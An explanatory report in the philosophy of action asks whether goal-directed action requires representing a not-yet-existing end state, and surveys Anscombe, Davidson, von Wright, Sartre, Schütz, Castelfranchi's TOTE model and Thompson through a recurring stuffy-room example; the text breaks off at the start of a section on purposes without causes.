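# Does goal-directed action require representing a state that does not yet exist?

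## What the question asks

Goal-directed action is action an agent takes for some end, such as opening a window to let in fresh air. Philosophers ask what distinguishes it from things that merely happen, and psychologists and control engineers have asked similar questions about animals and machines. A common answer is that the agent has the end in mind beforehand. On this view, a person who airs a room thinks of it as fresh while it is still stuffy, and that thought guides what she does. Philosophers disagree about whether all goal-directed action depends on such a thought, or on anything like one.

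Acting is different from something merely happening. Someone who opens a window to air a room is acting. If a gust of wind opens the window, the room may get just as much air, but nobody has done anything.

Two further cases lie between these, and the four together make a useful test for any theory of action. All four involve a stuffy room with one closed window. In the first, a gust blows the window open. In the second, the window is a temperature-controlled vent, and a motor opens it when the room gets warmer than a set value. In the third, a person walks in and opens the window from habit, as she does every morning whether the room is stuffy or not. In the fourth, a person notices the stale air and opens the window to air the room. Almost everyone agrees that the gust does not act and that the person airing the room does, but theories disagree about the vent and the person acting from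 habit.

### Action, end and function

An action is something an agent does for a purpose, as opposed to something that merely happens in or to it. Behaviour is wider and includes any movement or output of a system, so the vent's opening is behaviour whether or not it is an action. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we take the fact that my arm goes up away from the fact that I raise my arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the contrasting case of a sleeper whose arm rises because someone tickles them. It also distinguishes a fire burning a log from ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird, and these in turn from what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice.

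The question concerns only what agents do for an end. It excludes actions without a purpose, if there are any. On one reading of the *Daode Jing*, a Chinese classic, the best way of acting (*wuwei*, or "nonaction") is conscious but not purposeful. Some Western philosophers hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason.

The end state of an action is the state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about or keep in being. When someone airs a room, the end state is the fresh room, and the open window is a means to it. Watching the movement alone will not always reveal which is which. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made this point in the Gifford Lectures' *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). He called the change that defines an act its result, and whatever that change goes on to cause its consequences. Opening a window has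 the open window as its result, and a drop in temperature may be a consequence. But there is also such an act as cooling the room, and the drop in temperature is the result of that one. The two acts can involve exactly the same muscular contractions. What makes the cooler room a result or a consequence depends, von Wright thought, partly on the agent's intention. (He used "end-state" more loosely, for the last stage of any change, so that in his vocabulary the gust's work has an end-state too.)

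A goal is an end that the system itself pursues, however one explains that. A function is an effect for which natural selection, learning or a designer has picked out a trait, behaviour or device. The vent has the function of keeping the room cool, even when its motor jams. Its designer had a goal, but whether the vent also has one is a separate question. The habit may have a function too. Perhaps the person took it up because it freshened the room, and it persists although she no longer thinks about the air. Teleological explanation, which explains something by what it is for, covers both goals and functions. People readily say both that the vent "opened to cool the room" and that the person "opened it to cool the room", so the wording cannot settle whether either of them internally represents a cool room.

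### Representation and direction of fit

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong or unfulfilled, and guides behaviour because of what it stands for. A footprint in snow is not a representation in this sense because, although it depends on the boot that made it, it cannot be wrong or unfulfilled. To see what the condition about guidance requires, suppose someone writes "air the room" on a piece of paper. If another person folds the paper and wedges the window open with it, the paper holds the window open because of its thickness, and would work as well with different words or none. If that person instead reads the words and opens the window, the meaning of the words makes the difference. An inner state counts as a representation only if it guides behaviour in something like this second way.

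If I believe that the window is open and it is shut, my belief is mistaken and I should change it. If I intend to open the window and it is still shut, that makes my intention unfulfilled, not mistaken, and the window is what needs to change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while an intention is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the standard illustration, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say "butter" and the man comes home with margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the shopper's is in what he bought.

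So representing a state that does not yet exist is not enough for goal-directed action. Someone can expect rain tomorrow without acting to bring it about. The person airing the room may also predict that it will be fresh by noon, and she will revise that prediction if she is wrong. Her movement is supposed to be an action because she has a representation with the other direction of fit, one that the fresh room would fulfil.

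### Three things called "counterfactual"

Writers on action use the word "counterfactual" for at least three different things.

One such state is a goal that has not yet been reached. While the person's hand is on the latch, the room is still stuffy, though it may be fresh in ten minutes. Calling the fresh room "counterfactual" is imprecise, because it may later become actual.

The state may also never come about. Suppose someone opens a window to air a room, but smoke from a neighbour's bonfire pours in. She still opened the window in order to air the room, even though the room was never aired. Cases like this give the idea of a represented goal much of its appeal. A fresh room that never exists cannot have guided her, so whatever did must have been present already, and the obvious candidate is a thought of a fresh room. But a skill, a learned response and a feedback mechanism are also candidates,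 since they too are present before the movement. There may also be a limit to how remote a goal can be. In the early 1960s, von Wright held that nobody can even try to do what they are convinced is humanly impossible, and gave the example of jumping to the moon.

The last use concerns the state that would have obtained had the agent not acted. To act, in von Wright's phrase, is to interfere with "the course of nature", and interference implies a comparison with how things would have gone otherwise. This is the counterfactual element in action. If a spring pulls a door open the moment it closes, he argued, then there is no such act as opening that door, although there may be an act of keeping it closed. He wrote *p* for a state of affairs, ~*p* for its absence, *T* for the passage from one occasion to the next, and *d* for doing. With *p* as "the window is open", this gives four elementary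 acts:

| Act | Symbol | Window beforehand | If the agent does not act | If the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening it | *d*(~*pTp*) | closed | stays closed | open |
| Closing it | *d*(*pT*~*p*) | open | stays open | closed |
| Keeping it open | *d*(*pTp*) | open | closes | open |
| Keeping it closed | *d*(~*pT*~*p*) | closed | opens | closed |

The phrase "a state that does not yet exist" describes the goal of opening a window better than the goal of keeping one open. Someone who holds a window open against the wind is maintaining a state that already exists. The closed window she is preventing is the state that does not exist.

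Von Wright considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each shot being enough to kill. The victim would have died even if one of them had held back, yet von Wright thought it right to say that each killed him. He therefore compared the act only with what nature would have done, leaving other agents out. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022), find the scheme too strong for another reason. It requires that the outcome follow if the agent acts and not follow otherwise, when other people and chance usually affect the outcome too. They require only that the agent contribute. For example, cutting the tape on a parcel with a knife may lead to any of several futures. The parcel is open in all of them, and the contents are damaged in one. The agent has contributed to whichever future comes about only if things would have ended differently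 without the cut.

However it is stated, this comparison can hold without anyone having it in mind. It also does not distinguish a person from the weather, because the window would have stayed shut if the gust had not blown. Von Wright drew the distinction by including an agent in the definition, but he said only a little about what makes something an agent. Counterfactual comparisons can still be evidence of what someone is trying to do. Compagno, in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, proposes inferring intentions from behaviour with the kind of reasoning researchers use to find causes. For example, if a person would have opened the window even if the air had already been fresh, she was probably not opening it to air the room.

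In this report, a "non-actual" state is one that does not exist when someone represents it, whether or not it comes about later. "Counterfactual" refers only to what would have happened if things had gone differently. The dispute about goal-directed action is mainly about non-actual states.

### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that action requires a represented end could be about what action is. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. On this reading, the answer is the representation of an end. A single conceivable case of action without a represented end would refute the claim, even if no creature has ever acted that way.

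The requirement could also be causal, meaning that every action has a representation of its goal somewhere in its causal history. This might be true of all existing animals without being part of what "action" means. Refuting it would take a real case of action without such a history, which experiments can help to find.

The two claims can both be true. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so its causal history is part of what it is, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought of intentional action similarly. According to the theory that grew out of his work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way.

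Finally, the claim could be that explaining an action properly requires mentioning its end. This is the weakest of the three claims, and many people who reject the other two accept it. "In order to air the room" mentions a fresh room, and we may need that phrase to understand what the person is doing. But it does not follow that a state inside her represents a fresh room and causes her arm to move. Defenders of non-causal theories accept that a good explanation reveals the agent's goal, but deny that having a goal consists in having mental states that cause the movement.

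How much the explanatory reading commits us to depends on what it takes to have a mental state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so supports successful predictions of its behaviour, and on that view the vent might qualify fairly easily. Most defenders of the standard theory hold instead that the agent must really have inner states with the right content. Even for animals, it can be hard to tell whether an explanation needs such states. Kim Sterelny has argued that a plausible explanation in terms of an animal's desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which one can understand as simpler mechanisms that represent nothing.

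### The requirement and the answers to it

The representational requirement is the thesis that behaviour is goal-directed action only if the agent represents the behaviour's end state. It states only a necessary condition, so action may require more than this representation. For example, a person in a stuffy room may be wishing for fresh air when a gust opens the window. She represents the end state and it comes about, but she has not acted.

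An opponent of the requirement can still accept that agents represent some things. The person who opens the window from habit presumably sees where the latch is, but the opponent denies that she must also represent the end she acts for.

Opponents can reject the requirement for some agency or for all of it. The encyclopedia's entry on agency distinguishes the claims that some non-human agents have no representational mental states, that much human agency can be explained without such states, and that all agency can be explained without them. Because the requirement is universal, any of these claims would defeat it if the agency in question is goal-directed. A defender can reply that the standard theory describes only intentional agency, and that simpler creatures have agency of a more basic kind. But if the defender refuses to call a creature's behaviour goal-directed action only because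 the creature represents no end, the requirement becomes true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

There are four main families of answer:

- Action needs a represented goal, because an inner state that stands for the end must cause or guide the movement.
- Purpose lies in the order of the action itself, in the way one step is for the sake of another, and an agent who acts intentionally knows this order without observing it.
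- Purpose is a pattern of self-correcting behaviour. Arthur Collins's account, which Grigore (2022), in *Explaining Actions*, examines, treats an action as compensation for a lack that the agent perceives, in the way a helmsman corrects a ship's course or a thermostat corrects a temperature. Whether the thermostat's set point represents anything is a further dispute.
- Skilled and simple action needs no represented goal, because a practised person or a simple organism can respond to what the situation calls for without representing where the response will lead.

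## The view that action needs a represented goal

The best-known statement of the idea that an agent has the end in mind beforehand is Marx's comparison of an architect with a bee in *Capital Volume One* (1867). Marx granted that a bee's cells put many architects to shame, but he thought even the worst architect differs from the bee because the architect "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality".

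Marx also thought that the purpose governs the work from beginning to end. The worker has to keep his will in line with it, which takes attention, and more of it the less he enjoys the work. In the case of the stuffy room, the thought of fresh air would therefore start the person's arm moving, keep her tugging at a stiff latch, and determine when she has finished.

But he was describing only a form of labour that he took to be exclusively human, and he set aside what he called its first, instinctive forms. Someone could accept the whole comparison and still hold that a bee acts for an end when it builds a cell, even though it doesn't imagine the cell first.

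The Austrian philosopher and sociologist Alfred Schütz defined action in terms of an imagined result. In *On Multiple Realities*, Schütz (1945) used "conduct" for whatever a person does that has a meaning for them, including what they do from habit but not reflexes such as the knee jerk. "Action" is conduct that the person has devised in advance, on the basis of a project. Since a daydream can have a project too, he added that purposive action requires an intention to carry the project out. On these definitions, opening the window every morning without thinking is conduct but not action.

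According to Schütz, someone who makes a project imagines the act as already over. She thinks of it in the future perfect tense, as in "I will have aired the room." Her expectations are empty at that point, and the finished act will either fulfil them or fail to. He held that this is why only a completed act can be a success or a failure. In his view, while she is acting, her attention is on the room rather than on herself, and she has to stop and look back to consider what she has been doing.

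Schütz's account of what the agent represents is more exact than Marx's. But he defined "action" as involving a project, so his account cannot be evidence that everything we ordinarily call goal-directed action involves one.

### Sartre on lack

Jean-Paul Sartre argued in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that people act only when they see their situation as lacking something, and that they can see a lack only by conceiving of a state of affairs that does not exist. His example was a French worker in 1830. The worker may well revolt if his employer cuts his wages, because he can easily imagine a life less wretched than the one the cut would impose. But he does not act against his poverty in general, because he cannot conceive of a society without it. Sartre thought that we decide our suffering is unbearable only once we can conceive of something better, whereas most people suppose that suffering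 leads us to imagine something better.

In *Liberté individuelle et action historique dans L'Etre et le néant de Sartre*, a commentary on this passage, Cardin recalls the other workers Sartre discussed, the silk weavers of Lyon. They rose in 1831 after their pay collapsed and took the city, but they did not know what to do with it and gave up. Cardin treats the worker's revolt against a wage cut as a mere reaction rather than action proper. But Sartre explained even that revolt by something the worker could conceive of, so it looks more like an action with a modest end.

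Sartre concluded that no actual state of affairs can bring about an act by itself, because an act is directed at a non-actual state, and nothing actual can determine what is non-actual. Morriston (1977), in *Freedom, Determinism, and Chance in the Early Philosophy of Sartre*, objects that this does not follow. Even if an actual state cannot determine a non-actual one, it may still determine someone's aiming at the non-actual one, because the aiming is itself actual. For example, stale air and a dislike of it could cause a person to want a fresh room, even though the room is not fresh yet.

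Morriston suspects that Sartre had a better argument in mind. People find a room stuffy only by comparing it with a state they would prefer, and without that comparison the stale air gives them no reason to act. This is more plausible, but it leaves open whether people's preferences have causes. Sartre's case for radical freedom therefore fails, but the representational requirement needs only his claim about lack, which survives.

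### Desires, beliefs and plans

If aiming at something is itself a real event or state, it can be a cause. When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers denied this. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, uses the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude." These philosophers thought that even here the decision did not cause the kneeling. The history gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

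Davidson held that an agent's reason for doing something has two parts:

- a "pro attitude" towards actions that have a certain property, and
- a belief that this action, under a certain description, has that property.

A pro attitude can be a desire, an urge, a moral conviction, a social convention or a passing whim. The person in the stuffy room favours actions that would freshen it, and she believes that opening the window is one. Davidson called this pair of attitude and belief the primary reason for the action, and he argued that it causes the action.

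The words "under a certain description" are there because one action can be described in several ways. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler, all in one action. His wish to have the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, if someone opens a window for fresh air and lets in a wasp, her wish for fresh air is a reason for opening the window but not for letting in the wasp.

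The argument that reasons are causes turns on the word "because". People can have a reason to do something, and do it, and yet not do it for that reason. Suppose that the person in the stuffy room wants fresh air, and also wants to overhear the neighbours quarrelling. Opening the window would serve both wishes, but on this occasion she opens it only in order to listen. Both wishes would justify opening it. Davidson's explanation of the difference is that only the wish to listen caused her to open it. Anyone who rejects this has to find some other way of distinguishing the reason she acted on from the reason she merely had. (The cause must also work in the right way, since a desire can produce a movement by accident, and philosophers have found it very hard to say what the right way is.)

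Davidson also pointed out that wants are general. When someone turns on a light, they do it at an exact moment and in a particular way, but countless other ways would have satisfied the want. An agent can therefore represent an end sketchily, as Marx's architect can without imagining every brick. Sometimes there is no further end, and people who say they did something "for no reason" may mean only that they wanted to do it. In that case the end is just to have done it, and the agent needs to represent very little to meet the requirement.

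Desire and belief do not seem enough to explain how people pursue an end over months. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman added a distinct state, the intention, which commits the agent to a plan. Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022), which draws on Bratman, gives the example of someone who decides in February to go to Capri at Easter. She is not yet doing anything about it, but the intention already affects what else she can decide. She sets money and time aside. She cannot sensibly intend to take two holidays that clash, though she can wish for both. The plan also has some priority over new temptations, so she does not have to reconsider it every time a friend suggests somewhere else.

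Bratman treats intention as a basic kind of mental state alongside belief and desire. Castelfranchi disagrees, arguing that an intention is a goal the agent has chosen over competing goals after judging that it is possible and will not come about without her. He also complains that philosophers who start from desires forget about duties and orders, which people often carry out without desiring to. This objection does not apply to Davidson, whose pro attitudes include a sense of duty.

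Plans are good evidence that people represent their goals, because someone who plans in February to visit Capri at Easter may have nothing around her in the meantime to remind her of Capri. But someone who notices stale air and opens a window needs no such plan, and Bratman thought planning involved more than acting for a purpose.

### Three kinds of purposiveness

Cognitive scientists have made a similar claim about the mechanisms of the mind. In 2008 Giovanni Pezzulo proposed that a true cognitive mind, unlike a merely adaptive system, can represent what does not exist, including what is not yet true, what the organism cannot currently perceive, and what it desires. He added that the organism must produce the representation from within, rather than simply as an effect of what it is perceiving, and must use it to select and guide its actions. A footprint in snow and an image on the retina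 meet neither condition.

Pezzulo was describing minds, though, not defining action. His proposal supports the view that action needs a represented goal only if merely adaptive systems are incapable of goal-directed action, which opponents of that view dispute.

Castelfranchi divides purposive behaviour more finely. He thinks that psychologists too readily take any behaviour with an evident purpose to have an intention behind it, conscious or unconscious. He distinguishes three cases:

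| Kind | What the agent represents | How it works | In the stuffy room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Nothing about the effect | The effect keeps the behaviour going | Opening the window keeps mould away, which keeps the habit going, though she has never made the connection |
| Anticipatory classifier | An expected result | A situation sets off an action together with an expectation | She walks in, opens the window and expects a cool draught |
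| Goal | A wanted state | She compares the wanted state with the world and looks for an action if they differ | She notices that the air is stale and looks for a way to freshen it |

Castelfranchi writes the anticipatory classifier as C → A + Exp, meaning that a condition leads to an action plus an expectation. The expectation is often of a sensation, and it need not be conscious. For example, a driver who brakes expects the car to slow down without thinking about it. If the expected result arrives, it reinforces the response. He thinks this explains why behaviour learned through rewards can look intentional when it is not. He applies the same idea to guilt. People usually avoid doing wrong because they want to be decent rather than to escape guilt, but being spared the guilt may still reinforce their behaviour.

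Classifiers and goals both involve a representation of something that is not yet the case, but the representations have different effects when an action fails. Suppose the window opens and no draught comes. In a classifier, the failed expectation may weaken the response on later mornings, but it does not start a search for another way to get a draught. An agent with a goal starts from the state she wants, so she has a reason to try something else straight away if the room is still stuffy.

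The person who opens the window from habit may represent fresh air, in the sense of expecting it, without having it as her goal. If any representation of the outcome were enough, her routine would meet the requirement. But an expectation has the direction of fit of a belief, not of an intention. Defenders of the view should therefore require a representation with the direction of fit of an intention, and count her routine as goal-directed only if she has one. Her behavior on an ordinary morning will not show whether she does, so psychologists test what people and animals do when the outcome loses its value.

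The same behaviour can also be deliberate at one time and automatic at another. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light. An experienced driver stops automatically, but has to decide again when an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. Deliberate actions also have automatic parts. Castelfranchi points out that someone who intends to open a door does not separately intend to bend her fingers. So the requirement of a represented goal is plausible only for the action as a whole, not for each movement in it.

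The philosopher Kathy Wilkes argued that only organisms with language can represent goals. Castelfranchi replies that a goal can be a mental image, such as one of an empty glass or of a stove that is off. He thinks only goals about one's own goals need language, as when someone talks herself into keeping a resolution. If he is right, requiring a represented goal does not by itself exclude animals from goal-directed action.

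### The test-operate-test-exit loop

Castelfranchi takes his model of a goal from Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. Many behaviourists had taken the reflex arc, in which a stimulus leads to a response, as the basic unit of behaviour. *Images and Plans*, the book's opening chapter, contrasts them with psychologists who held that the effect of an event depends on how the organism represents itself and its world. The chapter's name for this inner representation is the "Image". In place of the reflex, Miller and colleagues proposed a loop that they called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. In the stuffy room it would run as follows:

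1. **Test.** The person compares the air in the room with the fresh air she wants, and they differ.
2. **Operate.** She opens the window.
3. **Test.** A few minutes later she compares them again. If the room is still stuffy, she goes back to operating, perhaps by opening the window wider.
4. **Exit.** When the air is as she wants it, she stops.

Let *x* be the state of the room as she perceives it and *g* the state she wants. The loop continues as long as *x* and *g* differ by more than she will tolerate. Her response in the loop depends on both *x* and *g*, whereas a reflex depends on *x* alone, so the same stuffiness always produces the same response. On a freezing night, she may care more about keeping warm and leave the window shut despite the same stale air.

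The person needs *g* from the first test, when nothing in the room matches it, so she must carry it with her in some form. Miller and colleagues used the example of a nail. Castelfranchi describes the goal as a mental image of the nail driven into the wall, which the person compares with the nail she sees. Loops can also contain other loops. To open the window, she has to turn the latch, and she may test whether the latch is free before she pushes.

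The temperature-controlled vent fits the same diagram. It compares a reading with a set value, runs its motor if the room is too warm, takes another reading, and stops the motor when the two match. If running this loop is enough to have a represented goal, the vent has one, and the requirement excludes much less than its defenders usually intend. If the set value does not represent anything, a represented goal must involve more than the loop. It might also involve searching for a suitable action, since the person can look for another way to freshen the room and the vent has only its motor.

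### The argument from timing

The simplest argument for represented goals is that causes do not come after their effects:

1. When the person reaches for the latch, there is no fresh room yet.
2. A state that does not yet exist cannot cause a present movement.
3. So the fresh room does not cause her to reach for the latch.
4. Something does cause her to reach for it, and this cause must be connected with the fresh room, or she would not be reaching for the sake of fresh air.
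5. Only a representation of the fresh room can exist now and be connected with it in the right way.
6. So a representation of the fresh room causes her to reach for the latch.

Few opponents would dispute the first three steps. These steps show that the fresh room does not cause her arm to move towards the latch, and they apply to any action whose end is still in the future. The argument depends on step 5, which says that only a representation could make the connection. But a habit may be connected with fresh rooms through the earlier openings that freshened the air, and the vent may be connected with them through its designer.

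The timing of causes establishes that actions have present causes suited to their ends. To conclude that these causes include a representation of the goal, the defender must also show that neither past success nor design could have made them suited to those ends.

### The argument from failure

People also pursue things that never come about, and here there is no future state to appeal to either. Philosophers turned such cases against the first cybernetic theories of purpose in the 1950s. An alchemist who tries to turn lead into gold is a better example than a person whose window lets in smoke, because no alchemist has ever succeeded:

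1. The alchemist heats lead in order to make gold, and he never makes any.
2. So his end cannot consist in a relation to gold that he makes.
3. But he has a definite end, since he is trying to make gold and not silver, and only gold would count as success.
4. So something else must make gold his end.
5. The best candidate is an inner state that only his making gold would fulfil.
6. So he represents the making of gold.

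Failure alone does not show that a goal is represented, since a jammed vent still has its function, and a habit can keep its function on a day when it achieves nothing. The alchemist differs from both because no earlier success in making gold can have shaped what he does, and nobody designed him to make it. For ends that no one has ever reached, a representation seems to be the best explanation of what the agent is trying to do. The alchemist's representation would both help cause his action and make it an attempt to produce gold.

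This conclusion covers only some action. Airing a room has worked countless times before, so an opponent can explain it by past success. A defender might reply that trying is the same kind of thing whether or not it has worked before. Until smoke drifts in, someone who fails to air a room may be doing exactly what she does when she succeeds. If her trying involves a representation when she fails, it presumably does when she succeeds too. That would extend the argument to all action, but only if trying has a single nature in people, animals and whatever else acts, which opponents have no reason to grant in advance.

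### The argument from changing means

Agents also keep an end while changing how they pursue it:

1. The person finds that the window is stuck. She props the door open, then fetches a fan, and finally asks the caretaker for the key to the skylight.
2. These movements have little in common as movements, and she may never have done some of them for this purpose before.
3. What they have in common is that, as far as she can tell, each would help to freshen the room. When the room is fresh, she stops.
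4. The best explanation is that she keeps a single representation of the fresh room and chooses each step by where she thinks it would lead.
5. So she probably represents the fresh room.

Of the three arguments, this one most directly supports the claim that a represented end guides behaviour. It also favours a goal over an anticipatory classifier, since a classifier includes an expectation about one action but no way to find another. The argument is still an inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on how varied and new the substitute actions are. A vent built to switch on a fan whenever its motor jams would need only a fixed list of responses, but such a list is much less likely to explain why someone thinks of the caretaker.

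Another rival explanation is that the agent tries things at random until the discomfort stops, as a trapped animal may thrash about until it gets free. The defender can reply that the person goes straight to things that could let in air, without rearranging the books or turning on the tap. We would not expect this if she were trying things at random.

The argument applies only to agents who would change their means if they had to. It doesn't cover a creature that has only one way of getting what it needs and gives up when that way fails. A defender can deny that such a creature ever acts for an end, but that makes flexibility part of the definition of goal-directed action, and the defender must then justify defining it so narrowly.

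### Whether the representation must be conscious

The German philosopher Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, sets a higher standard by counting something as an action only if a conscious representation of its goal plays a central part in causing it. What he calls behaviours can also have goals and fail to reach them, but they run automatically, with less sensitivity to context and little self-control. We may not notice them starting. By contrast, the agent can suspend or call off an action. He adopts this distinction for his paper and does not argue that it captures the ordinary meaning of "action".

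Metzinger applies the distinction to thinking. Deliberately working out a sum is a mental action, while mind-wandering is only behaviour, even if it turns out to be useful. Someone may also let her mind wander on purpose and then lose control of it, so that the action becomes mere behaviour. Even in a deliberate mental action, the agent may be able to represent very little of the end state. If someone adding 2 and 3 already had the answer in mind, there would be nothing left to work out, so she can represent her goal only as knowing what the answer is.

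Sartre also thought that acting involves consciousness of one's end, but he did not think this had to be an explicit thought. In one of his examples, someone helping her friend Peter thinks about Peter, not about her project of helping him. She still has an implicit sense of what she is doing, and Morriston notes that dwelling on the project could make her less effective at it. Castelfranchi describes people as aware of their intentions but leaves open whether behaviour can have an unconscious goal.

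None of the three arguments for the requirement depends on consciousness. An unconscious state could exist before the movement, represent an end that the agent never reaches, and stay the same while she tries one means after another. Adding consciousness to the requirement therefore takes a further argument, perhaps one that links consciousness to the ability to stop. It would also change whether some everyday behavior counts as action. Suppose a woman absorbed in a phone call gets up and opens the window because the air is bad, without any conscious thought of fresh air. If her wish for fresh air and her belief about the window caused her to do it in the right way, Davidson can say that she acted, but by Metzinger's standard she did not.

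## The view that purpose lies in the order of the action itself

Defenders of a represented goal locate an action's purpose in a state of mind that produces the movement. Other philosophers agree that the woman opens the window in order to air the room, but they think her purpose lies in what she is doing. She is turning the latch as part of opening the window, and opening the window as part of airing the room. In their view, this order among its parts gives the action its purpose, and nothing needs to happen in her mind beforehand. Elizabeth Anscombe began this tradition, and Michael Thompson developed it.

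### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If someone asks the woman why she is opening the window and she answers "To air the room", the question applies and she has given a reason. It does not apply if she says "I didn't know I was", perhaps because she has been leaning on the latch. A person who knocks a cup off a table because a noise startled him can also say why he did it, but he is naming a cause, not a reason. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question. But Anscombe thought that if people could never give any other answer, neither this sense of the question nor intentional action would exist.

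Asking "Why?" about each answer in turn reveals an order. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is operating a pump, operating the pump because he is replenishing a house's water supply, and replenishing the supply because he is poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe counted this as one action with four descriptions, each later one giving the intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. Thompson adds, in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), that someone reasoning from the end to the means would go through the same descriptions in reverse.

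Not everything the man does belongs in the series. He is also wearing out his shoes, but not for any purpose. If he knows about the poison but says that he was only doing his job, then poisoning the household is not part of his intention. But Anscombe did not let people settle their intentions just by announcing them. She held that nobody can do one thing so that a second will happen while accepting that the second will not happen. If the woman agrees that the yard is full of smoke and that opening the window will not freshen the room, but opens it anyway, she is not opening it to air the room.

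Unlike the gust and the vent, the person who opens the window from habit can presumably also answer the question, if only with "I always do." So she opens it intentionally, but "airing the room" belongs in her series of descriptions only if she would also say that she is doing that.

Anscombe denied that the order is a train of thought. She said it was absurd to write out someone's practical reasoning in full as if that described what went on in their mind. She also argued that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention any extra feature it has at the time. Oedipus, for example, struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally with the same blow, and a feature of the blow would belong to it however we described it. But this does not rule out Davidson's theory. A wish to strike this man fits only one description of the blow, so a causal relation to that wish could make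 the blow intentional under that description and not the other.

### Knowledge without observation

If someone asks the woman what she is doing, she can answer "Opening the window" without first looking at her hands. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and she meant her example of the shopper with his list to show how it differs from the knowledge of the detective who follows him. She described practical knowledge, in a phrase borrowed from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands".

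According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Anscombe meant a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and not an efficient cause, which brings it about. She seems to have thought that nobody can pay a bill except intentionally, whereas a stove can burn without understanding anything. The man's understanding of what he is doing at the counter is part of what makes it a payment. A formal cause need not come before its effect, so the argument from timing does not show that the woman needed a thought of fresh air before she moved.

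Davidson doubted that people who act intentionally always know what they are doing. In his example, someone presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that how to describe the case depends on whether he can try again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action explains. If he can check the copies and make more, he is making ten copies even while he has only five, and he can know that he is. If he has only one attempt, as in a copying competition, success would be too much of an accident to be intentional.

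An example from John Schwenkler is harder to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns. He knows that some of them are broken but not which, and the one he is filling happens to be intact. He has full control of what he is doing, so he seems to be filling the cistern intentionally, but he can only say that he thinks he is filling it.

Acting intentionally therefore probably does not require knowing everything one is intentionally doing, though Davidson accepted that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. Whether the man knows or only thinks that he is filling the cistern does not matter much for the question of represented ends, since he has filling it in mind either way.

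### Breaking eggs and making an omelette

Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) is about how one action explains another. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, gives Thompson's example: "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." Thompson calls this a naive explanation. A sophisticated explanation mentions a state of mind instead, as in "I'm breaking those eggs because I want an omelette." Thompson treats the naive kind as basic, whereas most philosophers of action start from the sophisticated kind.

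Thompson's case rests partly on grammar. "She made an omelette" describes a finished action, while "She was making an omelette" can be true even if she dropped the pan and never made one. Linguists call the first form perfective and the second imperfective. As Hurley (2009) explains in a review of *Life and Action*, Thompson holds that what explains an action is always something imperfective, a "developing process" to which the action belongs. The woman's breaking the eggs, for example, is part of the unfinished process of making an omelette. To say that she wants or intends to make an omelette is to place the egg-breaking in the same process, at a stage that may be too early to say that she is making one.

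Thompson also denies that intentions are attitudes to statements that could be true or false. Schütz's future perfect, for example, fits intentions badly. "I intend that I will have got home" sounds as if the speaker would be content for her friends to carry her there asleep, but she intends to go home, which is something to do. If intending is being on the way to doing something, we should expect what is intended to be an action.

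Thompson can therefore answer the argument from timing, which depends on the claim that only a representation can connect the woman's reaching with fresh air. If she is already airing the room when she reaches for the latch, the airing also exists now, and it has the right connection with a fresh room because a fresh room would complete it.

Hurley objects that making an omelette justifies breaking eggs only if something justifies making the omelette, and that explaining this by another action postpones the difficulty. Thompson can reply that explanation need not always appeal to a further action, since he holds that every intentional action explains some part of itself. Someone who moves her arm for no further reason moves it halfway because she is moving it all the way. This accounts for actions that have no further end, but it does not show what makes any end worth pursuing.

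People also have intentions that are hard to see as actions in progress. Someone may intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation. Someone walking home may intend not to be hit by a car, and it is hard to name the action she is partway through.

Impossible ends are a greater difficulty. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turning. If he is not walking home by the shortest route, his intention is not an action in progress. If he is, he is in the middle of something he can no longer do, and the natural way to explain this is that he has the shortest route in mind. An alchemist trying to make gold raises the same problem, except that his end was impossible from the start. It is odd to say that he is making gold, and if he is only trying to, we still need to know what makes gold his end.

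### Purposes without causes

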